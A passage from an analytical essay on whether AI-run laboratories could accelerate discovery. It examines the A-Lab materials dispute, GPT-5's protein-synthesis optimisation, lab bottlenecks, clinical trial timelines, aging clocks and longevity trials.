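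Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, and each lasted up to five days. It could have about 5,000 under way at once, but ten experiments that each depended on the result of the one before would still take up to 50 days. The software was designed to choose the series of experiments that would eliminate wrong hypotheses at the lowest cost in chemicals. King wrote that a better version would also take time into account.

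The University of Cambridge (2009), where some of the researchers worked, announced that Adam "fully automates the scientific process", but the published paper called the hardware and software "brittle" and advised keeping a technician nearby. King later wrote that Adam often broke down. His group also accepted that Adam's discoveries were modest, since people had supplied the model of yeast and the kind of question to ask.

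### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

In November 2023 a group at Berkeley claimed that its autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, which seemed much faster than people could discover new materials. The paper's original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The title and the numbers have since changed, and the current version is Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

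The targets came from calculations of which compounds should be stable. For each one, a program trained on published papers suggested up to five recipes based on those for similar materials, and another program chose a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged, so software can identify what is in the product by comparing its pattern with those expected from different compounds. If the target made up less than half of the product, an active-learning program used the failed reactions to suggest a new recipe.

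The laboratory tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. By the corrected count, it made 36 compounds, 30 of them with recipes that imitated published ones. Learning from failures produced the other six and increased the yield of three compounds that had already formed.

Specialists in crystal structures soon disputed what was in the powders. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper had counted as full successes:

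| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem concerns disorder in crystals. Atoms of magnesium and nickel, for example, might occupy different places in a repeating pattern (an ordered crystal) or be scattered at random over the same places (a disordered one). The database of calculated materials contains only ordered crystals, because the standard calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom in one place. It may therefore list a compound as never made when chemists have known its disordered version for decades.

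One such target was Mg₃NiO₄, which the group made after some manual work. If its atoms were ordered as predicted, the X-ray pattern should have had an extra peak at about 21 degrees. Leeman and colleagues found no peak there and concluded that the powder was an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Five other targets were related to Naples yellow, a lead-antimony pigment. Ancient Egyptians used several variants of it.

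The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not claim that their interpretations were final. The Berkeley group responded with a formal correction, *Author Correction* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2026), in which they explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-analysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data, leaving 36 successes out of 57 targets.

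The corrected paper counts a target as a success if the powder contains either an ordered or a partly disordered version. By that standard, the robots made the target in most cases, but the correction drops the claim of novelty, which had made the paper remarkable. The two groups still seem to disagree about how well some of the patterns fit.

The robots finished their work in 17 days, but more than two years passed before the correction was published. In this case the bottleneck had moved from making samples to identifying them. Leeman and colleagues wrote that automated analysis of X-ray diffraction patterns was not yet reliable. They also recommended a check that the A-Lab's analysis had lacked, which is to test whether known compounds explain a pattern equally well before announcing a new one.

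This helps Kelly's critics, because much of the delay came from poor reasoning about existing measurements, which a more intelligent analyst could have avoided without another experiment. But reasoning could not have settled every case. Tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and the resulting pattern may not show how they are arranged. Resolving this failure of identifiability takes a different kind of measurement.

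Other people have since made similar mistakes. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt examined the compound that Microsoft used to demonstrate MatterGen, its AI system for designing materials. He found that a disordered form of the compound was already known and was in the system's training data. A review of automated laboratories, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

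### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston and used it to make a protein more cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", and that autonomous laboratories can remove it.

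Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A biologist breaks open bacteria, keeps the extract that contains their protein-making machinery, and adds DNA with the instructions for a protein, along with amino acids, salts and a source of energy. The yield depends on dozens of ingredients, some of which help only in combination with others.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design plates with 384 small wells, enough for 78 recipes in four copies each plus the controls. A checking program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the product glowed. The group had chosen a fluorescent protein so that the robots could measure the yield this way. GPT-5 then received the results and designed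 the next plates.

The project had six rounds:

| Round | Plates | Recipes | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | It could use the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding ingredients it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | It gained internet access, analysis software, more data and a rival group's paper; staff improved the DNA and the extract |
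| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | The approach stayed much the same |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Staff selected designs with scoring rules written by experts |

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes across the six rounds, although the counts for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. They put the whole project at 36,000 recipes in six months. The best recipe produced protein at $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best published one. It also yielded 27 percent more protein per litre.

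GPT-5 was not responsible for all of that saving. The extract and the DNA made up more than 90 percent of the older recipe's cost, and the standard set-up for GPT-5's reactions used less of both, with 25 percent extract instead of 30 and a little over half as much DNA. At the published prices and yields, these two reductions account for roughly five-sixths of the saving per litre of mixture. GPT-5 still deserves credit for finding recipes that worked well with less extract. But performance jumped in round 3, when the model got better tools and a competitor's results while the staff improved the biology, so the jump doesn't show how much each change contributed.

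The comparison has other weaknesses. The $698 figure came from the other group's paper rather than from a side-by-side test of both recipes. Smith and colleagues report no parallel search by human experts or by a conventional optimisation program, so the study doesn't show that a language model was better than either at choosing recipes. When they tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six formed in amounts detectable with a standard laboratory test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations "significant".

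Only two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well it had designed contained only two sugars. Besides loading the machines, people grew the bacteria, prepared the extract, wrote all the robots' instructions and ordered the new ingredients. After round 0 began, copies of the same recipe gave very different yields, and staff reformulated several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them accurately.

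The timetable can be used to test Kelly's fourth premise, that experiments run at the pace of the things under study. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, six rounds of 20 hours would have taken five days. The project took six months. The chemistry therefore required at least about 3 percent of that time, and the rest went to preparation, queues for machines, repairs to the method and analysis. The group was already getting faster, completing the last three rounds in two months. A superintelligence with better equipment could presumably shorten such a project greatly before it had to wait for the chemistry.

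### Optimising a process and explaining it

GPT-5 had a known process, a list of ingredients and a number to improve. It didn't have to explain why a recipe worked, and neither does a chemist who only wants a cheaper product. But research on a disease often needs an explanation, because a doctor who doesn't know the cause may not know what to change.

Automated laboratories are already good at optimisation. In 2025 Ju Li's group at MIT reported in Nature on CRESt, a system that combines language models with robots. It tried more than 900 combinations of elements for use in a fuel cell and ran about 3,500 electrical tests in three months. Its best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The group had trouble reproducing results, partly because samples were slightly misplaced. It used cameras and an image-reading model to help find the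 causes, but people still did most of the troubleshooting.

Explaining the results requires choosing experiments differently. When Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret the results, it suggested, among other things, that a cheap chemical called spermidine increases the yield. In round 5, recipes with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 had chosen whole recipes, so the ones with spermidine may have been better in other ways too, which was also the problem with the pill in the healthy-user story. The cheapest recipe of all contained no spermidine.

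A biologist could test the claim by making the same recipes with and without the chemical, which the robots could do in about a day. The group didn't need this answer to reduce the cost, and called the model's explanations plausible but in need of further tests.

Adam came closer to explaining something in 2009, despite much simpler software. It tested what a gene does by comparing normal yeast with yeast that lacked that gene. But people had decided in advance that every answer would have the form "this gene encodes that enzyme". Many important discoveries required scientists to think of a kind of cause that nobody had considered before.

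Language models can suggest a wider range of causes. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies produced with OpenAI, describes immunologists who gave GPT-5 Pro their experimental data on 2-deoxyglucose, a sugar-like chemical. The chemical interferes with how immune cells get energy from sugar and how they attach sugar chains to proteins. The model suggested adding mannose, another sugar, which should restore the sugar chains. If the cells then recover, damage to those chains is the more likely explanation.

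The immunologists said that the model's suggested tests held up in the laboratory, and that they had missed some of its insights despite their expertise. People did the laboratory work, and a single case chosen by enthusiastic users is weak evidence of how often the suggestions fail. The mannose test was still the right sort of experiment, because the two explanations predict different results. An AI-run laboratory that regularly chose such experiments would be doing more than optimisation, and might also need fewer rounds.

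### Company and government plans

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a co-author of the A-Lab paper, founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with Liam Fedus, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI. The company raised $300 million from investors that September and said it wanted to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, among other materials. In October 2026, days after OpenAI released its mathematical manuscripts, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported Fedus's view of what should come next under the headline *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), or "ChatGPT co-creator Liam Fedus: After mathematics, AI should go into the laboratory."

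Lila Sciences, another American company, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars and says it is building "scientific superintelligence" that will run its own experiments. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, where it expected robots to make and measure hundreds of materials a day. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab's research, is chief science officer of a third start-up, Radical AI. The company's laboratory can make and test more than 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

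These claims are mostly about quantity, and the A-Lab case showed how little a count of samples can mean. Claims about time saved are harder to check. When the Swiss-American company Atinary opened a laboratory in Boston, its chief executive promised discoveries that "would otherwise take decades", but didn't specify which ones (R&D World, *Atinary launches its first self-driving lab in Boston*).

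Rock-Torcivia also repeats a market-research firm's statement that researchers with AI make 44 percent more materials discoveries. That figure matches the main result of a 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the preprint's data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Without another source, the figure is not good evidence of faster discovery.

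The US Department of Energy also has a national programme to speed up discovery with AI, the Genesis Mission, which it announced in November 2025. AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes how one national laboratory is contributing its instruments and data. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. This goal is far more modest than the prediction Kelly attacked, though there is no agreed way to measure research productivity.

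One project supporting the mission is FORUM-AI, an assistant for materials scientists. Berkeley Lab leads the four-year, $10 million project. Anubhav Jain, its principal investigator, said that scientists traditionally test one hypothesis at a time, and that the system should evaluate hundreds in parallel. Most of this would happen on supercomputers, though Jain said the system would "perhaps execute some robotic experiments".

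### Equipment, supplies and reliability

People who work with laboratory robots describe more ordinary delays. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, scientists use a robot called Big Kahuna to study battery materials. It can take weeks for a scientist, who knows what the experiment is for, and an engineer, who knows what the robot can do, to agree on the steps. Heather Job, the engineer who programs Big Kahuna, said that translating an idea into the robot's operations takes a really long time without a lot of training.

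Her colleagues developed AutoLabs, a group of AI agents that turns a scientist's request into instructions for the robot. They tested it on five experiments of increasing complexity and published a peer-reviewed study in June 2026. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* says that automating such work allows five to ten times as many experiments as people could practically do by hand. That figure only counts experiments, but if software could cut weeks of preparation to a day, it would also shorten every serial step that needs a new set-up.

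Robots can also do only what their designers foresaw. The A-Lab heated its samples for four hours and could not decide to regrind and reheat a powder, which chemists routinely do. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 failed because the reactions were too slow. When people reground some of the samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. The laboratory also handled everything in open air, so Szymanski and colleagues had to leave out materials that react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water.

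Supplies are another limit. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have made the protein cheaper, but the staff could not buy most of them. Smith and colleagues also wrote that chemicals and disposable equipment, not wages, account for most of the cost of an autonomous laboratory. Replacing people with robots therefore saves less money than one might expect, and running ten times as many tests may cost nearly ten times as much.

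Breakdowns remain common. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) describes laboratories that work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, and asks whether people can trust their results. An undetected fault is worse than a stoppage because the software will use the bad results to plan the next round, and a faster laboratory will make more mistakes before anyone notices.

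Even a laboratory that worked perfectly would do only part of the work of turning an idea into a useful product. IFP's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self Driving Labs*, a policy paper that supports such laboratories, says that a new material takes 20 years on average to get from the laboratory to deployment. Suppose that finding the material takes five of those years, and that scaling up production, testing durability and persuading manufacturers to use it take the rest. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory that did the first part ten times faster would cut the total only to 15.5 years. To save much more time, its owners would also have to speed up the factories and the durability tests.

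## Clinical trials and studies of aging

If an AI-run laboratory found a promising drug against aging within a week, doctors would still have to test in people whether it was safe and effective. These clinical trials take up most of the time between the first idea for a drug and its sale. They are the best evidence for Kelly's fourth premise, that experiments run at the pace of living things, although much of the time a trial takes has nothing to do with biology.

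### Where the years go

A drug company first looks for a molecule that acts on some part of the disease, then tests it on animals for toxicity. In Phase I of the human trials, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase II they give it to patients, usually a few hundred at most, and look for signs that it helps. In Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the results.

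*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives average durations for the first two stages, taken from an older estimate by Paul and colleagues. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* (2026) gives average durations for the later stages, based on data from 2011 to 2020. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated success rates from 10,954 attempts, each to develop a drug for a particular disease.

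| Stage | Duration | Share that pass | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | – | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Animal tests | 1 year | – | Biology: the animals have to react to the drug |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47.3% | Mostly administration, since the trial itself often lasts less than a year |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28.0% | Recruitment, biology and administration |
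| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55.0% | Recruitment, and biology: patients need time to improve or get worse |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91.8% | Administration |

The stages take about 16 years in total, including ten and a half after the first human dose. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drugmakers, gives a similar median of ten years for clinical development in 2025. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) gives a figure of 8.9 years for 2024, so drug development slowed while companies were rapidly adopting AI. The time needed to enroll patients also rose, from 14.9 months to 16.3.

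Companies also lose time between trials. The IQVIA Institute (2024) found that new drugs spend 45 percent of their development time in the "white space" between the end of one trial and the start of the next phase. The share ranged from 13 percent for rare cancers to 59 percent for infectious diseases and for heart disease. Roland (2025), in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, put the gaps in 2024 at 17 months, or about 15 percent of development time, so the share depends heavily on what counts as a gap. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months in 2025.

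During the gaps between trials, companies analyse results, plan the next trial, look for money and decide whether to go on. A superintelligence could do the analysis and planning in minutes. If the gaps took up 45 percent of a ten-year programme, eliminating them would leave 5.5 years. Kelly's premise does not apply to the gaps, because nobody is waiting for cells or patients to respond.

Failed trials waste even more time. Multiplying the four success rates in the table gives 6.7 percent, so about one drug in fifteen that enters Phase I reaches the market. Success in animals is a poor guide to success in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) reviews 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for sudden injuries, only a fifth of which led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose fate the reviewers could trace, regulators had approved three as new drugs for the injury studied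 in the rodents.

So far, AI seems to help with one of the four hurdles, Phase I. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three years, a much higher share than at similar companies without AI. The AI-enabled drugs did no better than the others in Phase II. The sample is small, and too few of the drugs have finished Phase III to compare results there. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier group of AI-discovered drugs. Nearly 90 percent passed Phase I, and about 40 percent, the usual rate, passed Phase II.

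This fits Daphne Koller's remark about good keys for the wrong lock. Phase I results depend mostly on whether the molecule is safe, while Phase II results depend on whether the theory of the disease is right. AI may not fully explain the Phase I results, because most of these drugs act on well-understood targets, where safety problems are rarer. If every drug had a 75 percent chance of passing Phase I and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 percent.

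### How many events a trial needs

To test whether a drug delays the serious illnesses of old age, doctors can divide volunteers at random into two equal groups and give one the drug and the other a placebo. They then count how many people in each group have a first heart attack, cancer or other major illness. The reliability of the result depends more on the number of these events than on the number of volunteers. If 3,000 people take part and nobody falls ill, the doctors learn almost nothing about whether the drug prevents illness.

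Statisticians express the effect as a hazard ratio, h, which is the rate of illness in the treated group divided by the rate in the placebo group. A drug that reduces the rate by 20 percent has an h of 0.8. Planners commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. They then need about

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

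The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms, which covers errors in both directions, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, so the trial needs about 630 events. A trial of a drug that halves the rate needs only about 65.

If 5 percent of the volunteers fall ill each year, 3,000 people supply 150 events a year and 30,000 supply 1,500:

| Reduction in the rate of illness | Events needed | Time with 3,000 people | Time with 30,000 people |
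|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 4.2 years | 5 months |
| 50% | 65 | 5 months | 16 days |

These times leave out recruitment, but they show that both money and a better drug can shorten a trial. Raising the effect from 20 to 50 percent saves about as much time as recruiting ten times as many people. This is the strongest point about trials against Kelly, who wrote as if nature fixed the length of an experiment. The length of this one depends partly on how good the drug is, and a more intelligent designer might make a better drug. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar point in his forecast of much faster medicine.

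However, the table assumes that the drug works at full strength from the first day. A drug that slows the build-up of damage may make little difference for years, because the volunteers still have the damage they started with. If the effect takes three years to appear and then reduces the rate by 20 percent,

trial time = 3 years + 630 / (events per year)

With 30,000 people the trial takes three years and five months, and with 300,000 it takes three years and two weeks. No number of participants would bring it below three years. The early illnesses are equally common in both groups, so they also make the effect harder to see unless the planners have decided in advance not to count them.

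### Covid-19 vaccines

The fastest large trials in recent history tested vaccines whose effect was strong and quick. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, and the FDA authorised it on 18 December, eleven months after the design was settled.

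Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their vaccine on 27 July 2020 and had about 43,000 volunteers by the time they reported. They counted cases from a week after the second dose, which came three weeks after the first. By 18 November they had 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, a reduction of about 95 percent. People in the placebo group were developing Covid-19 at a rate of roughly 7 percent a year. This is not much higher than the rate in the table, so much of the trial's speed came from its size, the strength of the vaccine and the short wait for protection. The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half the volunteers, and more cases would not have shortened that wait.

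Companies and governments also removed most of the other delays, which took money and urgency but no superintelligence. They overlapped the trial phases and built factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The IQVIA Institute found that Covid-19 programmes were the fastest of any and had the least idle time between phases.

Moderna's two-day vaccine design is a point against Kelly, because it worked without revision. Its designers could do this because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape. The trials were still necessary. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine against the spike protein, and many people expected it to do about as well. In a 2021 trial with some 40,000 volunteers, it reduced cases by only 48 percent. New variants of the virus and CureVac's choice of chemistry may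 each explain part of the difference.

### Lifespan studies in mice

Treatments for aging are much harder to test than vaccines because the events a trial counts are slow to come and the effect may be slow to appear. As a compromise, the Interventions Testing Program, funded by the US National Institute on Aging, has tested possible life-extending compounds in mice since the early 2000s. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas run each test at the same time, so they check one another's results without making the study longer. They use genetically varied mice, since a compound might help only one inbred strain, and enough of them to have a good chance of detecting a 10 percent change in average lifespan.

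Their best-known result came from the drug rapamycin. They had planned to give it to young mice, but it broke down in the food, and by the time they had solved the problem the mice were 600 days old, roughly equivalent to 60 in a person. They gave the mice the drug anyway, and in 2009 they reported that the age by which 90 percent of the mice had died rose by 14 percent in females and 9 percent in males. A treatment that works when started late in life could help people who are already old. It is also faster to test, because a study that begins with old animals ends sooner.

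Other results would have been hard to guess. Acarbose, a diabetes drug, lengthened the lives of male mice much more than those of females. Resveratrol, a compound in red wine that had extended the lives of yeast and worms, did not extend the lives of mice on a normal diet. Metformin, another diabetes drug, had slightly extended the lives of male mice in an earlier study but had no statistically significant effect in the programme's test.

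The programme starts testing a few compounds each year and waits about three years for each group of mice to die. Always starting with older mice might cut the wait to two years. More money would allow the programme to test more compounds in each round, but would not shorten the wait.

### The TAME trial

The best-known plan to test a drug against human aging uses metformin, despite the result in mice. Michigan Public's *A cheap drug may slow down aging* (2024) says that millions of people take metformin for diabetes, and that research suggests it may also protect against heart disease, cancer and cognitive decline. Nir Barzilai, a physician at Albert Einstein College of Medicine, leads the effort to start the trial, called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin).

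According to the American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial*, 14 institutions would follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to see whether metformin delays diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. The trial would not measure lifespan directly. Fight Aging!'s *Discussing the State of the TAME Clinical Trial, Metformin to Slow Aging* (2022) quotes the view that a human lifespan study would take decades and be "astronomically expensive".

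Counting diseases as well as deaths would let the trial detect an effect sooner. If about 2 percent of the 3,000 volunteers died each year, there would be 60 deaths a year, and detecting a 20 percent reduction would take ten and a half years. If 5 percent died or developed one of the diseases each year, detecting the same reduction would take 4.2 years, and a six-year trial could detect a reduction of about 17 percent.

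Barzilai and other scientists met the FDA in 2015, and the agency accepted their general approach. Eleven years later they still do not have enough money. MedPath puts the trial's cost at $45 million to $70 million, roughly 2 to 3 percent of the $2.1 billion that Isomorphic Labs raised in May 2026. The Milbank Memorial Fund explains that nobody would profit from a positive result, because metformin costs pennies a day and no company has a patent on it. It adds that the FDA does not recognise aging as a disease for which it can approve a treatment. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* reports that by 2019 Barzilai had secured a large part of the funding and was still looking for the rest. The federation is still asking for donors on its page.

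The organisers have spent almost twice as long looking for money as the trial would take. The delay comes from a lack of funding, not from a shortage of intelligence or the pace of human biology. An AI could draft better funding applications, but it would still have to persuade the same people to pay.

The trial is also needed because the existing data on metformin are unreliable. A British study in 2014 found that people with diabetes who took metformin outlived people without diabetes. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* calls that study flawed, and researchers who examined Danish records in 2022 did not find the same advantage. Doctors tend to prescribe metformin in the early stages of diabetes, so those who take it start out healthier than other diabetics. The physician Peter Attia cites a randomised trial in 1,874 men with advanced prostate cancer, in which metformin did not significantly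 improve survival. He notes that metformin might still prevent cancer, but that a prevention trial would take too long, cost even more and need too many men.

### Surrogate endpoints and aging clocks

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as a blood marker, that doctors use in a trial in place of the outcome that matters, such as death. It can save a lot of time. Companies testing HIV drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood for about a year, because earlier trials showed that patients whose virus level falls live longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA usually grants based on a surrogate, finish clinical development about three years sooner.

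Early measurements can also show a company that a drug is not reaching its target. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* (2026) credits them with raising Pfizer's Phase II success rate from 19 to 53 percent, though other changes at the company may have contributed. It also warns that a marker can replace the real outcome only after researchers have validated it for that use.

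In the 1980s, heart doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would save lives. In a large American trial, researchers gave 755 heart-attack survivors one of the drugs and 743 a placebo, after checking that the drugs suppressed the extra beats in these patients. Over an average of ten months, 63 people died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats.

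Researchers on aging hope to use aging clocks as surrogates. These are formulas that estimate a person's age from measurements of the body. In 2013 Steve Horvath published one based on chemical tags at 353 places on human DNA. Its estimates were usually within about four years of the person's true age. A trial that tested whether a drug slowed the clock might take one or two years instead of twenty.

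A clock that estimated age perfectly would give 70 for every 70-year-old, healthy or dying, so a more accurate estimate of age does not make a better surrogate. Later clocks therefore predict the risk of death. Researchers can check such a clock quickly if they have stored blood from people whose deaths are already on record. They measure the old samples, calculate the clock's prediction for each person and compare the predictions with the order in which people died. A cleverer analyst could probably build a better clock from these existing data.

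But this check covers only people who did not take the new drug. Grey hair also predicts death fairly well, but dyeing it does not help people live longer. To trust a clock as a surrogate, researchers need to know that treatments that slow it also prevent deaths, by roughly the amount the clock predicts. That requires trials that ran long enough to record deaths. If blood samples survive from past trials of statins or blood-pressure drugs, researchers could start with those instead of waiting for new trials. A treatment that works in an entirely different way might still mislead them, as the heart drugs misled doctors.

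Aging clocks still give different results. In a two-year American trial, researchers asked healthy adults to eat 25 percent less, and they cut their intake by about half that much. In 2023 a re-analysis of their blood found that one clock, which estimates the current pace of aging, showed a slowing of 2 to 3 percent. Two others, which estimate how much a person has aged so far, showed no clear change. Researchers can't tell which clock was accurate until enough of the volunteers have died, and even then about 200 volunteers may be too few to tell.

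### Rentosertib, reprogramming and dogs

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the AI-designed drug furthest along in testing against a disease of old age. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico used its software to choose the protein to block and then to help design the molecule. The company says discovery took 18 months instead of the usual four and a half years.

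In June 2025 Insilico and its partners published the results of a Phase II trial in China. The 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and doctors measured how much air they could breathe out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3. The result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the margins of error overlapped. The trial was also designed mainly to check safety, and lung capacity is a surrogate for survival. Although each patient was treated for only 12 weeks, more than a year passed between the first dose and the first results. Phase III trials for this disease usually treat each patient for a year.

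Partial reprogramming is a more direct attempt to reverse aging. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult mouse cell into something like an embryonic stem cell. In 2020 David Sinclair's group at Harvard reported that three of these genes, omitting one linked to cancer, could restore some vision in mice with damaged optic nerves. The genes seemed to make the cells younger without changing what type of cell they were.

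Sinclair co-founded Life Biosciences, which developed the three genes into a treatment called ER-100. In January, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor* that the FDA had approved a human trial. According to Longevity.Technology's *FDA clears first human trial of epigenetic reprogramming therapy*, the trial is the first of its kind, and the treatment is for damaged retinal cells in people with serious eye diseases. In June the company announced that it had treated its first patient, according to Brueck (2026) in *The First-Ever Reverse-Aging Drug Was Just Injected Into a Human*.

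The trial will give about 18 people one injection each into the eye to test whether the treatment is safe. Refractor's headline, *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, therefore goes far beyond the evidence. According to the article, the company chose the eye because it is fairly well contained if something goes wrong. This is a sensible precaution, since reprogramming can cause tumours in mice if it goes too far. It also adds a step, because doctors are unlikely to treat a whole body before they know what happened in the eye. The first human injection came five and a half years after the mouse results were published.

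Trials in dogs could produce evidence sooner than trials in people. Dogs live in human homes, get many of the same diseases as people and age about seven times faster. The San Francisco company Loyal is testing whether a daily pill called LOY-002 helps older dogs live longer and stay healthier, in a trial of about 1,300 dogs at some 70 veterinary clinics. Because the dogs are already old, Loyal can expect results within a few years.

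In February 2025 the FDA accepted that LOY-002 had a "reasonable expectation of effectiveness". This is one of the requirements for conditional approval, which lets a company sell an animal drug for up to five years while it collects full evidence. Loyal also has to satisfy the agency about safety and manufacturing. The FDA thus agreed in principle that a drug's purpose can be to extend life, though only for dogs. Success in dogs would make a human trial more attractive to investors but would not replace one, because a drug that suits the metabolism of dogs may not suit people.

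### Faster rules

The FDA made several changes in 2025 and 2026 that reduce administrative time. In April 2025 it announced that it would phase out compulsory animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, in favour of methods such as computer models and cultured human tissue. In June it created vouchers that promise selected companies a review in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which can let researchers use earlier evidence and so enrol fewer people. In February its leaders said that one convincing Phase III trial, with supporting evidence, would normally be enough for approval, instead of the traditional two. Roland also notes that the FDA has drafted guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications.

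The savings in time are modest. A voucher that cuts ten months from a 16-year path shortens it by about 5 percent. Companies often run two Phase III trials side by side, so dropping one saves money and requires fewer patients but doesn't necessarily save time. The animal tests take about a year, and many drugs will still need some of them.

Montana went further in May 2025, when it passed a law allowing licensed clinics to sell treatments that have passed only Phase I. Supporters of longevity research campaigned for the law. Patients there could receive a treatment perhaps eight years sooner, but at the usual success rates only about one in seven of these treatments would later prove good enough for approval. The clinics might also produce little evidence of which treatments work, because paying patients seldom agree to take a placebo.

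### Treatments that repair damage

Anissimov suggested that doctors might repair the body's damage without fully understanding aging. If this is possible, it would also answer much of the objection about slow trials, because the benefit of a repair can appear at once, while the benefit of a drug that slows damage appears gradually. Replacing the clouded lens of a person with a cataract, for example, improves their sight within days. If ER-100 restores lost vision, doctors should be able to measure the improvement within months.

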